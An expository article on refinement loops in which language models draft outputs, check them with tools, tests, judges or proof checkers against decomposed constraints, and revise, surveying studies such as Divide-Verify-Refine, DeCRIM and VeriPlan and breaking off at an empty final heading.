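# Refining language-model outputs against checkable constraints and tool signals

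## How a loop of drafting, checking and revising works

A language model can write a report, a program or a proof in one pass, but the result often misses something the user asked for. One remedy is a loop in which the model writes a draft, a check compares the draft with the stated requirements, and the model tries again if the check finds a fault. What the loop can achieve depends largely on the check, which may be a few lines of code, a full test suite, a proof checker or another language model.

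Suppose a user wants a notice about a water shutoff, under 100 words long and with exactly four bullet points. The language model that writes it is the generator, and its first draft has four bullets and 118 words. The verifier, here a short program, counts both and reports that the draft is 19 words too long. The generator uses the draft and this report to write a second version, which has 91 words but only three bullets because the generator merged two of them. The third draft has 94 words and four bullets, so it passes and the loop stops. The program doesn't check whether the date in the notice is correct.

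Each of the two requirements is a constraint, something that a draft either meets or does not. Together they form the specification, which may leave out part of what the user wants, as the date shows. The word count is a tool signal: it comes from running a program and owes nothing to the generator's own opinion of its work. In general form the loop is short:

```
for round = 1 to budget:
    if round = 1 or the strategy is resampling:
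        draft = generate(task)
    else:
        draft = revise(task, draft, report)
    report = run_checks(draft)
    if every check passes:
        return draft
return "no draft passed"
```

Of the two branches, repair rewrites the existing draft using the report, while resampling generates a new draft from the original prompt without giving the generator any information about the failure. The loop needs a budget because it might never produce a draft that passes.

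LaVoie, Andujar Lugo and colleagues (2026), in *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement*, ran the repair version on engineering models. SysMLv2 is a textual language for describing systems such as cameras or blood glucose meters, and the verifier was a checker that engineers use in production. If P is the original description and Mₖ the draft after k repairs, one round consists of three steps:

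- Dₖ = C(Mₖ): the checker C produces a list of errors.
- Rₖ = g(P, Mₖ, Dₖ): a fixed program g assembles the description, the draft and the errors into a new prompt.
- Mₖ₊₁ = f(Rₖ): the language model f writes the next draft.

Four language models each worked on 151 descriptions, for a total of 604 cases. The first draft passed in 51.16% of cases. The pass rate rose to 84.44% after one repair and 94.37% after two, and every case had passed by the seventh repair. In the early rounds, each repair fixed about two thirds of the remaining failures. The study compared the loop only with its own first drafts, so the results do not show how much of the improvement came from the error messages and how much from having more attempts.

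### What a verifier returns, and how it errs

A verifier can return a verdict, which accepts or rejects the answer, and feedback, which describes what is wrong. Researchers often study these loops using graph colouring. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, some of them joined by lines, called edges. The solver must give each vertex one of k colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. The checker in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) adds an entry to a list of issues if vertices lack a colour or the colouring uses too many colours, and one for every edge whose two ends have the same colour. It returns the list as feedback, and its verdict is a pass only if the list is empty.

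Resampling needs only the verdict, but repair can also use the feedback. The designer must decide whether to give the model just the word "incorrect", the first conflicting edge, or every conflicting edge. Feedback can also be a number. In *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models*, a survey of the early methods, Pan, Saxon and colleagues (2023) note that a score is convenient for ranking drafts but gives less detail for correcting them than a comment in ordinary language.

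Verdicts can be wrong in two ways, which most papers call false positives and false negatives:

| | Output is correct | Output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier accepts | Correct acceptance | False acceptance |
| Verifier rejects | False rejection | Correct rejection |

A verifier is sound if it never accepts an output that violates the specification it checks. The word counter, for example, is sound with respect to length. A sound verifier can still accept an output that isn't what the user wanted, as when a notice with the wrong date passes a check of its word and bullet counts. It can also reject outputs that meet its specification, so a verifier that rejected everything would be sound but useless.

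Published verifier error rates are not always comparable, because papers use different denominators. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, define the false positive rate as the probability that the verifier accepts an answer, given that the answer is wrong. Others report the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which also depends on the generator. For example, suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct drafts and 10% of wrong ones. If half of the drafts are correct, 10% of those it accepts are wrong, but that share rises to 50% if only one draft in ten is correct.

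### Why checking can be easier than producing

The loop makes sense only if recognising a good draft is easier, or at least more reliable, than writing one. There is a strong argument that this holds for graph colouring. A program can check a colouring by going through the edges once, so the work grows in proportion to the size of the graph (*BeyondBench*, 2025), while the number of possible colourings is kⁿ for k colours and n vertices. A graph with 17 vertices and 24 edges has about 129 million candidate colourings with three colours, and checking each one takes 24 comparisons. Clever search avoids trying them all, but the problem is NP-complete for three or more colours, so a fast method for every instance would yield a fast method for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

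The argument applies only when the generator proposes a colouring. If it instead answers that no valid colouring exists, going through the edges can't show whether that answer is right. Models commonly give this answer when a valid colouring does exist. This mistake made up most of the errors of nearly all the models that Heyman and Zylberberg (2025) tested on eight-vertex graphs in *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features*.

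On other tasks, checking has less of an advantage over producing an answer, or none. Lu and colleagues tested 37 language models on nine sets of problems and found that verification brought larger gains on mathematics and logic puzzles such as Sudoku than on questions of knowledge. Confirming a fact takes much the same knowledge as supplying it. *The Future of Facts* (2026), however, found that models checked invented facts better than they produced them, but only within a certain range of exposure to those facts in training. The advantage seems to persist in very hard mathematics. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models marked their own solutions to frontier problems step by step, and each judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly.

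A language model may check a solution badly even when checking is easy in principle. A program can check a graph colouring by visiting every edge, but a language model given the same graph in a prompt may not do this. In *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong*, Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) asked GPT-4 to check 100 correct colourings of graphs with 10 to 17 vertices. It accepted two, and typically rejected the others by objecting to two vertices of the same colour that had no edge between them.

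That was an early model. Two years later, Heyman and Zylberberg tested reasoning models, this time as solvers. These models still invented edges, but the best made almost no errors on small graphs. OpenAI's o3-mini, at its highest effort setting, made none in 2,500 trials when the problem was worded mathematically. Better models do not simply remove the difficulty, because generators improve too. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used 15 models as both generators and verifiers and found that verifiers caught a smaller share of wrong answers when the generator was stronger.

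### Where the loop came from

The idea of generating a solution and then checking it is as old as artificial intelligence. In their Turing Award lecture, Newell and Simon (1976) described problem solving as generating possible solutions until one passes the test that defines the problem. They argued that intelligence lay in generating good candidates early. In this scheme, often called generate-and-test, the test shows only whether a candidate passes.

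Program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs from specifications, added feedback. In *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs* (2006), Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues had a programmer write an incomplete program and a separate specification, and a synthesiser fill the gaps. Lecture slides from the University of Washington credit them with counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, which alternates between two phases, as *CounterExample Guided Neural Synthesis* (2020) describes. The synthesiser first finds a program that meets the specification on a few sample inputs. The verifier, typically a logic solver, then looks for any input on which the program fails. If it finds one, it adds this counterexample to the samples and the synthesiser starts again, but if no such input exists, the program is correct.

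Suppose the program should return the larger of two numbers, and the only sample is the pair (3, 1). The candidate "return the first number" works for that pair, but the verifier finds that it fails on (1, 2). The next candidate must be right on both pairs, which also rules out "return the second number", so the synthesiser has to try something else, such as comparing the two numbers.

Every new candidate satisfies all the earlier counterexamples, as *Satisfiability-Based Methods for Reactive Synthesis from Safety Specifications* (2016) points out, so every round eliminates at least one candidate. Jha and Seshia (2015), in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, observe that the loop is therefore guaranteed to end if the number of possible programs is finite, but not if it is infinite. They also assume that the verifier answers every query correctly. Because the loop calls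 the verifier in every round, *Sciduction* (2012) recommends it for problems where verification is significantly easier than synthesis.

When a language model replaces the synthesiser, the outline of the method stays the same, but the guarantee no longer holds. Even if the prompt contains every earlier complaint, the next draft may repeat an old fault or, like the second draft of the notice, introduce a new one.

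Two methods from 2023 made such loops popular with language models. In the first, *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), a single model uses different prompts to write a draft, comment on it and rewrite it, with the earlier drafts kept in its context. Each comment locates a fault and suggests a change. For example, the model might comment that "worth considering" is too lukewarm a phrase for a favourable hotel review. The loop stops when the model finds nothing to improve, when a score passes a threshold, or after four rounds, and it returns the highest-scoring draft.

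On mathematics problems, this raised the success rate from 71.3% to 76.2%. The model also sped up more programs when it received specific comments (15.6%) than when it was told only that something was wrong (10.4%). Some of the larger gains were in matters of taste, such as the tone of a review, where the researchers judged the outputs themselves without knowing which method had produced each one.

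*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) starts from a signal of success or failure, which in some of the paper's tasks comes from outside the model. The model uses this signal and a record of the attempt to write a short reflection on what went wrong, and the prompt for the next attempt includes the latest one to three reflections. In a text game where the task was to examine a mug under a desk lamp, the model wrote that it would have been better to find the lamp first. The game then started over. This version of the method falls between repair and resampling, because the model makes a new attempt using its reflection on the old one.

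For programming tasks, the model wrote up to six tests and ran them. The results are tool signals, but the tests themselves can be wrong if the model misunderstands the problem. On HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, the loop raised GPT-4's success rate from 80% to 91%.

### What the loop depends on

The first condition is that the checks must match the goal. When the same researchers ran the same loop with GPT-4 on MBPP, another set of Python exercises, it scored 77.1%, slightly below the 80.1% GPT-4 scored alone. They traced the difference to the tests. On MBPP, 16.3% of the programs that passed their tests were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. In the engineering study, LaVoie and colleagues got all 604 of their models accepted, but they caution that acceptance does not show that a model faithfully represents the intended system, a problem that a stricter checker would not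 have removed.

The second condition is that revision must fix more problems than it introduces. In the engineering study, when an error persisted from one round to the next, it was usually because the generator had not changed the flagged passage. Revision can also undo earlier gains. In one run of Self-Refine on inventing an acronym, successive drafts scored 11, 17, 12 and 17 out of 25. Because scores can drop in this way, the method keeps the best draft rather than the last.

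Revision is most dangerous to a draft that is already right, so the second condition also depends on the verifier. Shinn and colleagues considered false rejections less harmful than false acceptances, since the generator may notice that a test is faulty and leave its code alone. Their experiment with 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust gives some reason for doubt. GPT-4 alone solved 60% of them, and the full loop solved 68%. Without the tests, the model reflected and revised with no signal that it could stop, and it solved only 52%. Shinn and colleagues attributed this to "harmful edits". The result is only four problems worse than GPT-4 alone, but the colouring experiments suggest the same risk. GPT-4 produced a valid colouring at some stage for 40 of the 100 graphs but, acting as its own verifier, recognised none of them.

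## Splitting an objective into constraints that can be checked

Users usually describe a task and its conditions together in a few sentences instead of listing constraints. A person or program must turn those sentences into a specification before any check can run. This step, called decomposition, determines what the loop can detect, which is why the date in the water shutoff notice went unchecked.

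### Divide-Verify-Refine

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Divide-Verify-Refine*, have the language model do the decomposition and leave the checking to tools. One of their examples asks for a statement about fashion or style with at least five sentences and exactly four bullet points. The method, which they first released in 2024, works through it as follows:

1. The model splits the instruction into three constraints, on the topic, the number of sentences and the number of bullets.
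2. For each constraint it picks a tool from a fixed set: a topic classifier, a sentence counter and a bullet counter.
3. It sets the parameters. The bullet counter receives the number 4, and the sentence counter receives "at least" and 5.
4. Every tool runs on the first draft. A tool returns "true" if the draft passes, and otherwise a sentence that names the error and the direction of the repair. Here the draft has two bullet points and needs two more.
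5. The model rewrites the draft to fix one failed constraint. Its prompt contains the instruction, the draft, the feedback and up to eight past repairs of the same type, such as other drafts that had the wrong number of bullets.
6. If the bullet counter accepts the new draft, it replaces the old one, and the repair goes into the store of examples for later tasks. Then all the tools run again.

The loop ends when every tool returns "true" or when five attempts in a row have failed.

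A model can recognise that it needs a word counter even if it can't count words, and the method relies on this. When Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, judged whether a response met a constraint, it was right 55.7% of the time, little better than a coin toss. When it chose tools, 94.7% of its choices were correct. But it missed about one in eight of the tools it needed, and a constraint without a tool isn't checked.

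To test the loop, Zhang and colleagues wrote 6,000 instructions, 1,000 for each number of constraints from one to six. They used 21 types of constraint, including limits on length, required keywords, bans on commas and answers in a given language. An instruction counts as satisfied only if the response meets every constraint in it. The table gives the percentage of instructions that Llama-3.1-8B satisfied:

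| Method | 1 constraint | 3 constraints | 6 constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single draft | 90.5 | 62.5 | 25.3 |
| Revision after the model's own reflection | 91.6 | 63.7 | 25.7 |
| Best of up to five drafts, chosen by the tools | 92.1 | 71.1 | 36.3 |
| Repair, told only whether the draft passed | 94.2 | 72.5 | 37.2 |
| Repair, told which constraint failed | 93.8 | 75.4 | 43.2 |
| Divide-Verify-Refine | 94.5 | 78.4 | 49.2 |

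The gain is small for one constraint and large for six, and it grows as the feedback gets more detailed. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the full method's count of attempts restarts after each successful repair, so it can make more than five attempts. In a small timing test with another model, Mistral-7B, the full method still took about as long as choosing among five drafts (33.9 seconds per instruction against 32.3). Mistral-7B was weaker throughout, and the loop raised its rate at six constraints from 6.3% to 23.6%.

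Removing either the detailed feedback or the store of repairs reduced the gain. Filling the store beforehand with repairs from another 6,000 instructions raised the last figure in the table only from 49.2% to 49.6%. The loop still helped when the word counter was somewhat inaccurate. With random errors added (a standard deviation of 20 words), 81.5% of responses met their word limit, compared with 88.0% for an accurate counter and 68.2% for single drafts. But a sentence counter that was always off by four eliminated the gain on sentence limits.

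### Constraints that code can decide and constraints that need a judge

Nearly all of those 21 types are hard constraints, meaning that code can decide whether a text meets them. A soft constraint needs a person or a language model to judge it. *LLM Self-Correction with DECRIM* (Ferraz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) quotes a user who wanted a Twitter post "with no hashtags" that made fun of humanity in a "funny and mean tone". The hashtag rule is a hard constraint, which a one-line program can check, and the tone is a soft one. The topic classifier in the fashion example falls in between because it runs like any other program but learned its task from examples and can misjudge a topic.

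Many authors also use "hard" and "soft" to describe importance, so that a hard constraint must hold and a soft one is a preference. A sample prompt in *RubricBench* (2026), for example, lists "exactly 5 points" under hard constraints and puts style under a separate, optional heading. It is easy to confuse importance with whether code can check a constraint, and a designer who does so will treat the checkable constraints as the most important, even though the user with the Twitter post presumably cared about the tone at least as much as the hashtags.

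Designers can rewrite a soft constraint as a hard one that a program can check. For example, "be concise" can become "use fewer than 100 words", but then a padded text of 90 words passes and a tight one of 110 fails. Other designers drop the soft constraint. *CIFE* (Gunnu, Guttula and Patel, 2025) presents a benchmark of 1,000 Python tasks with about seven constraints each, and keeps only constraints that are atomic (one requirement each), relevant and objective. In the paper's worked example, a web service for a product inventory, this filter removed the requirements to write unit tests and to comment the code. The filter makes sense for a benchmark, but a loop that applied it to a user's request would no longer check for things the user may want.

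Standard checkers do not cover most of the constraints in real requests. Ferraz and colleagues built a dataset, RealInstruct, from public conversations with AI assistants. It has 302 requests containing 1,055 constraints, and only 6.3% of the constraints matched any of the 25 types in IFEval, a widely used set of instructions that code can check.

Their method, DeCRIM, therefore replaces the tools with a critic. The model writes a response and lists the constraints in the request. The critic, which is also a language model, then considers each constraint separately and explains which ones the response violates, and the generator rewrites the response. The critique and the rewriting repeat up to ten times. The generator was Mistral 7B, and the experiments varied both the source of the list and the critic. The trained critic in the table is a copy of Mistral that learned from GPT-4-Turbo's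 judgements. The figures are percentages of requests with every constraint met:

| List of constraints | Critic | RealInstruct | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (single draft) | None | 76.8 | 60.1 |
| Written by the generator | The generator | 75.2 | 60.1 |
| Written by the generator | Trained critic | 80.5 | 60.8 |
| Checked by people | The generator | 78.5 | 62.3 |
| Checked by people | Trained critic | 82.4 | 64.9 |
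| Checked by people | The benchmark's own scorer | 93.7 | 80.4 |

A better list of constraints improved results by two to four percentage points with either critic, but the choice of critic mattered more. When the generator did everything itself, splitting the request into constraints didn't help. The paper's headline gains of 7.3% and 8.0% are relative. They correspond to 5.6 and 4.8 percentage points, and come from the set-up with the trained critic and a list checked by people. Each row also reports the result for whichever number of rounds worked best in that set-up, which slightly overstates the benefit of the loop.

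The 93.7% in the last row needs more caution because GPT-4-Turbo was both the critic and the scorer for that row on RealInstruct, so the generator revised its responses using feedback from the model that scored them. Human judgment is not a fully reliable alternative either. Two groups of paid annotators judged whether responses met the constraints, and their agreement was only 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

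### The arithmetic of many constraints

Suppose that a generator meets constraint i with probability pᵢ and that its failures are independent of one another. The probability that a draft meets all k constraints is then the product:

P(all k) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

If a generator has a 90% chance of meeting each of six constraints independently, it has a 53% chance (0.9⁶) of meeting them all. To meet all six 90% of the time, it would need to meet each one 98.3% of the time. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), GPT-4o followed an instruction about bullet points 88% of the time and one about the number of sentences 73% of the time. At those rates, it would get both counts right in about 64% of attempts at a request like the one about fashion.

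The same multiplication applies to the checks. If each of six independent checks wrongly rejects 2% of good outputs, together they reject 1 − 0.98⁶, or about 11%, of good outputs, and the loop sends those drafts for unnecessary repairs. With 20 checks the figure is 33%. Suppose each check also misses 10% of violations of its constraint. A draft that violates one constraint then passes all six checks about 9% of the time, but a draft that violates two passes less than 1% of the time. A long list of imperfect checks therefore stops most drafts with several faults but also rejects many faultless ones.

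The measured rate of meeting every constraint can be higher or lower than the product of the individual rates. Llama-3.1-8B met a single constraint 90.5% of the time, which would give 55% for six, but it met all six only 25.3% of the time, probably because each constraint becomes harder to meet as the list grows. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) measured this effect in 15 models, with up to 12 constraints at a time and a program to check each one. The average success rate per constraint followed the formula 72.0% × 0.922ᵏ⁻¹ for k constraints, which falls to 41% at eight. Even GPT-5.5, the strongest model tested, satisfied fewer than half of the prompts once they had seven constraints. Models that could correct their own answers or try five times handled only one or two more constraints before their performance collapsed.

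On programming tasks, multiplying the success rates for individual constraints underestimates how often a model meets all of them. GPT-4o met 92.4% of the constraints in the benchmark by Gunnu and colleagues. If each task had seven independent constraints, it would fully succeed on 58% of tasks, but the measured rate was 65.6%. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini met 96.7% of constraints and fully succeeded on 84.0% of tasks, against a prediction of 79%. The comparison is rough because the number of constraints varies from task to task, but one would expect these results if failures cluster in the hardest tasks.

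Vasileva found little dependence between failures. The average correlation between two constraints was 0.07, and most of it came from features that constraints share. For example, a text with the wrong number of sentences fails every constraint that depends on that number. The calculation still has to be done separately for each model. Raising the pooled 41% to the eighth power gives less than 0.1%, but 5.7% of the responses met all eight constraints, partly because the pool mixes strong models with weak ones.

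Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, conclude instead that conflict between instructions drives the decline. For all 231 pairs of 22 instructions, they compared how often a model met both instructions with the product of its separate rates for each. Fifteen pairs were logically impossible. Of the rest, about 12% failed significantly more often than the product predicts, although the exact count depends on the statistical rule. For example, a model never produced exactly five bullets together with a section headed "Assumptions", although the two are compatible. In other pairs, one instruction helped the model meet the other. A required section, for instance, gives the model somewhere to cite its sources.

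The two studies disagree less than it seems, because they chose their combinations differently. Vasileva removed combinations that no text could satisfy, which at 12 constraints meant rejecting about 98% of random draws. Anand and Chattaraj left impossible combinations in, arguing that nobody screens real prompts for them. Multiplying the individual rates gives a fair first estimate for a list already cleared of contradictions, provided that those rates come from prompts of the same length.

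### How decomposition goes wrong

A missing constraint is the hardest error to notice, because a loop reports no failure for a requirement it never checks. *RubricCraft* (2026) illustrates this with an invented request to add a "Total" column to one sheet of a workbook and leave the other sheets unchanged. The initial criteria are that the column exists, each total equals the sum of its row, and no other sheet has changed. One attempt uses formulas. Another enters the same totals as fixed numbers, which pass the check but will be wrong as soon as someone edits a figure in the row. A third uses correct formulas but also restyles a heading on another sheet. The criteria don't require formulas or specify whether restyling counts as a change, and these gaps become apparent only when real attempts are compared.

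Results on the programming benchmark give an idea of how much a list of constraints can leave out. Gunnu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to judge separately whether each program did what the task required. GPT-4o met every listed constraint in 65.6% of tasks, but it met them all and wrote a fully correct program in only 47.9%. By GPT-4o-mini's judgments, more than a quarter of the programs that met every listed constraint were not fully correct.

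Models also invent constraints. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that lists written by language models frequently contain requirements the task never stated. An agent that has completed the task then loses marks, and in a repair loop it would go on to change a finished result. Conditional requests cause a related problem. If the user asks for organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if the shop has no organic ones, a list that requires both is wrong whatever the agent buys. The paper's remedy is to mark such criteria as conditional and decide which apply after the attempt.

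*Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026) attaches a word-for-word quotation from the task to every checklist item, to guard against invented requirements, and freezes the list before anyone sees an attempt. The quotations can't recover a requirement that the user left unsaid, such as the need for live formulas. Attempts can reveal what is missing, as they did with the workbook, so a designer can use trial attempts to improve the list and then freeze it before the real ones. This avoids fitting the criteria to the attempts they will judge.

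Splitting a request in the wrong place changes its meaning. Zhang and colleagues give the example of four bullet points with two sentences in each, which their method doesn't handle because it treats constraints as independent. If the model split this into "four bullets" and "eight sentences", bullets of one, three, two and two sentences would pass both checks. A split can also count one requirement twice. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) proposes treating a criterion as redundant if removing it changes only the distribution of points. By this standard, "the code compiles" and "the code passes its tests" are not redundant, since the second depends on the first but measures something else. In a loop that requires every check to pass, a redundant criterion is harmless if its check is perfect, but otherwise it adds another chance of a false rejection.

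Some constraints contradict each other. In *MulDimIF*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) generated instructions by adding constraints step by step, and discarded any that had become contradictory, such as a demand for all-lowercase text that also contains uppercase words. A system serving a user can't discard the request, and a loop that doesn't recognise the contradiction will keep revising until it reaches its limit. Anand and Chattaraj had a model rewrite the list of instructions once beforehand, grouping them and adding a note on which of two conflicting ones takes priority. Across lists of 8 to 20 instructions, this raised the share that GPT-5-mini followed by 11 percentage points, but it made no reliable difference to Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest of the three models in the main test. A note can't make contradictory constraints compatible, so someone still has to decide which one to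 give up.

Even with a sound list, a repair can break a constraint that the draft already met. *Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) criticizes both Divide-Verify-Refine and DeCRIM for this, and attributes the problem to their failure to model how constraints interact. In one repair that Zhang and colleagues reproduce, a text about music had six sentences where the limit was four, and it also needed at least three placeholders for details such as a name or an address. The model joined two sentences and deleted the last one, which contained one of the four placeholders, leaving just the three required. If it had deleted the sentence with two placeholders instead, the text would have met the sentence limit but failed the placeholder check.

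Divide-Verify-Refine accepts a repair if the targeted constraint now passes, even if the repair breaks others. It reruns all the tools in the next round, so they would detect the missing placeholder. But because the attempt counter resets after every successful repair, the published algorithm could loop forever if two repairs kept undoing each other. Capping the total number of rounds prevents this. A stricter loop could also reject any repair that reduces the number of constraints met.

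### When the parts pass and the whole fails

Planning is the clearest example of why checking each part separately is not enough. For a traveller with $1,000, a $400 fare, a $450 hotel and $250 for meals may each look reasonable, but together they cost $1,100. The budget is a global constraint, which has to be checked against the whole plan, unlike a local constraint such as the type of hotel room, which concerns only one part.

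Lu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Decompose, Plan in Parallel, and Merge*, built a travel planner around this distinction. Four copies of a language model separately plan transport, accommodation, attractions and meals. Each proposes several options, and programs check them against the local constraints and return any violations for repair. Each planner's prompt also includes an instruction to leave money for the others. Another copy then merges the options, starting with transport and attractions, then adding accommodation and finally meals. It tries the possible combinations, and the programs check these against both the local and global constraints. If no combination meets every constraint, the system returns the one that meets the most.

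The researchers tested the system with separate planners on TravelPlanner, a benchmark with 13 constraints, five of them global. When Qwen2.5-32B wrote plans in one go, it met 79.5% of the commonsense constraints, but only 2.8% of its plans met every constraint. A loop that checked and repaired the plan as a whole raised this to 36.7%, and the system with separate planners reached 58.9%. With the stronger model DeepSeek-R1, the rate rose from 17.8% for plans written in one go to 87.2%.

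With Qwen2.5-32B, the full system's rate was 58.9%. It fell to 20.0% without checking and repair, and to 49.4% without the warning to leave money for the others. Most of the loss from removing the warning was on the budget and minimum stays, which are both global constraints. The rate was 46.1% when the system merged only the first option from each planner, so part of its advantage comes from trying many combinations. The researchers adapted the programs that guided the repairs from the benchmark's scoring code, so the results show how well the system satisfies a known checker.

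TravelPlanner's constraints are already written as code, whereas *VeriPlan* starts from a user's own words. In one of its test problems, a family counsellor must escort three relatives from a waiting room to another room, one at a time. The first and second relatives must not be left alone together, and neither must the second and third. A plan that begins with the first relative fails because it leaves the other two together, even though each escort follows the one-at-a-time rule. The solution is to take the second relative first and later bring that person back for a while. Checking each step in isolation would not distinguish the two plans.

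*VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) uses a model checker, a program that examines every state in a plan for violations of rules written in formal logic. GPT-4 translates the user's request into these rules with the help of templates, such as one for events that must happen in a certain order. It then translates each rule back into English, and the user confirms it or asks for another version. The model checker applies only the confirmed rules and reports any that a plan breaks to both the user and the planner. The planner has three tries before the user has to adjust something.

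The user can also relax a rule with a slider. At 100%, any violation invalidates the plan. Below 100%, the rule becomes a preference, and a violation produces only a warning. Lower settings also make the system less likely to check the rule in a given round, so the same plan may produce a warning in one round but not in the next. Four of the 12 people who tried the system said they couldn't tell what a given percentage would do.

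Each of the 12 participants used the full system and three reduced versions. They rated the version without the rule translator significantly lower for performance, usefulness and satisfaction. Five gave up on that version after at most two attempts because it had misunderstood their rules and they couldn't correct it. Removing just the sliders significantly lowered only the usefulness rating. These are opinions from a small group, and the study did not measure how many plans were correct.

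Confirmation can also miss errors, because the user approves an English sentence while the model checker applies a formula. One template in the paper is for a robot that must keep cleaning until it has finished or its battery is dead. The formula contains a stray "not", so it requires cleaning only until the robot has finished or its battery is *not* dead, which a fully charged robot satisfies without cleaning anything.

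## What different tools can certify

A model checker would apply the faulty cleaning formula perfectly and pass a robot that never cleans. The worth of an acceptance therefore depends on what the tool examined and what it took for granted. The table orders the common kinds of verifier by how much follows from an acceptance, strongest first:

| Tool | Input | Signal | Typical false acceptance | Typical false rejection |
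|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker or program verifier | A formal statement and a proof, or a program with its specification | Acceptance, or an error at the step that failed | A valid proof of a statement that differs from the intended one | A true statement whose proof leaves out a step |
| Model checker or constraint solver | A formal model and a property | "Holds", a counterexample, or "unknown" | A model that omits something the real system does | A counterexample that the real system can never reach |
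| Compiler or type checker | Source code | Acceptance, or errors with their locations | A well-formed program that computes the wrong result | A safe program that the language's rules forbid |
| Test suite | A program, sample inputs and expected results | Pass or fail for each test | A program that fails only on inputs nobody tested | A correct result in a form the test did not expect |
| Search or retrieval | A claim or a query | Passages of text | A false claim that a retrieved page repeats | A true claim that no retrieved page mentions |
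| Trained classifier | A text | A label or a score | A violation unlike the training examples | An innocent text that resembles a violation |
| LLM judge | The request and the output, often with criteria | A verdict, a score or a comment | A fluent answer with an error the judge would also make | A correct answer in which the judge imagines a fault |

The table ranks tools by certainty, but a highly ranked tool may still certify very little. When a type checker accepts a program, it rules out narrow kinds of error, such as adding a number to a word, for every input the program could receive. A test suite checks whether the results are right, which is what users care about, but only for the inputs someone chose. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes an AI system that translated zlib, a compression library, into the programming language Lean. The translation passed the test suite, and the system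 then proved the code correct for every possible input.

Acceptance by a tool in the first four rows implies a definite fact, even if only that a program gave the expected results on 12 inputs. Acceptance by a classifier or a judge implies only that an error is less likely, and how much less depends on the classifier or judge. Search falls in between because it establishes that a page contains certain words, but somebody still has to decide whether those words support the claim.

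### Search engines, interpreters and classifiers

*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) is an early general design that uses several of these tools in one loop. Pan and colleagues class it as a method that uses feedback from outside the model, which they consider particularly useful for errors the model might not recognise on its own.

In CRITIC, a language model drafts an answer, checks it with a tool, writes a critique based on what the tool returns, and rewrites the answer. The model needs a few worked examples in its prompt but no further training. For a factual question, the model writes queries for a search engine and reads the passages it returns. For a mathematics problem, the model writes a short program, and a code interpreter returns the result or an error message. For offensive text, a trained classifier returns a toxicity score.

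With ChatGPT as the generator, the loop raised scores for word overlap with the correct answer by an average of 7.7 points on three sets of factual questions. It added 7.0 percentage points on three sets of mathematics problems and cut the probability of toxic text by 79.2%. The model dates from 2023, and the toxicity figure warrants some caution because the same scoring service supplied the feedback and measured the outcome.

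The three signals also support different conclusions. A program that adds two prices when it should subtract them still runs without an error, so a clean run is weak evidence that the program fits the problem. With search, the generator judges whether a passage supports its answer. It can misread a correct passage and keep a wrong answer, so a reliable source does not make the check reliable.

### What a production tool accepts

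Compilers and similar tools give firmer results, but the results of two tools can differ for the same text. LaVoie and colleagues' translation loop stops when a production engineering tool reports no errors. They also ran the 604 first drafts through a parser, which checks only grammar, such as word order and matching brackets. The parser accepted 369 drafts, and the production tool accepted 309.

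A loop that used the parser as its verifier would have accepted the other 60 drafts, or 16% of the grammatical ones, even though engineers could not have used them in the tool. Every draft that passed the tool also passed the parser. The production tool is stricter because it also checks rules that span the whole model. For example, every name must refer to something that exists, and the types of connected elements must match.

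Even the stricter tool never receives the user's description, which appears only in the generator's prompts. One description in the study is of a blood glucose meter that must alert its user when the battery runs down. A draft could satisfy the tool's rules even if it declared a battery and an alarm without connecting them, or left out the alarm entirely.

LaVoie and colleagues calculate, with 95% confidence, that the loop would fail to produce an accepted model in fewer than 0.5% of similar cases. This bound covers only acceptance, and most of the accepted models describe structure, such as parts, ports and connections, with very few formal requirements. The researchers suggest adding simulations and checks that trace each requirement to the model. Those checks would need the description, or something derived from it, as a second input.

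### Why a formal proof is the strongest case

A proof checker can certify more because the generator must supply the reasons along with the answer. The generator can find a proof by any means, including guesswork, because the checker verifies every step against fixed rules of logic. In Lean, a programming language and proof checker, a small component called the kernel verifies the steps. Several programmers have written independent kernels, and a presentation from Lean (2026) notes that disagreements between them expose bugs that no single kernel would catch.

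The kernel can still accept an invalid proof, though this is rare. According to the July release notes from Lean (2026), the release fixed a bug that let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of any statement. An independent kernel did not have this bug, but Ramana Kumar, who discovered it, showed that a single proof could exploit it together with a different bug in the independent kernel.

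Until recently, formal proof took too much human work to use in most refinement loops. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) cites a rule of thumb that formalizing one page of an undergraduate textbook takes forty hours of human work. If a page of research takes 20 times as long, formalizing OpenAI's 166-page paper on the Navier-Stokes equations would take 166 × 40 × 20 = 132,800 hours. OpenAI verified its proof in Lean in 17 hours.

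Machine-written proofs can be so large that running the checker is difficult. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a mathematician recounts trying to compile 13 million lines of Lean code that Anthropic had generated to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. The mathematician's own computer ran out of memory, and the code compiled only on a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory that Anthropic provided.

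### From a failed proof to a better one

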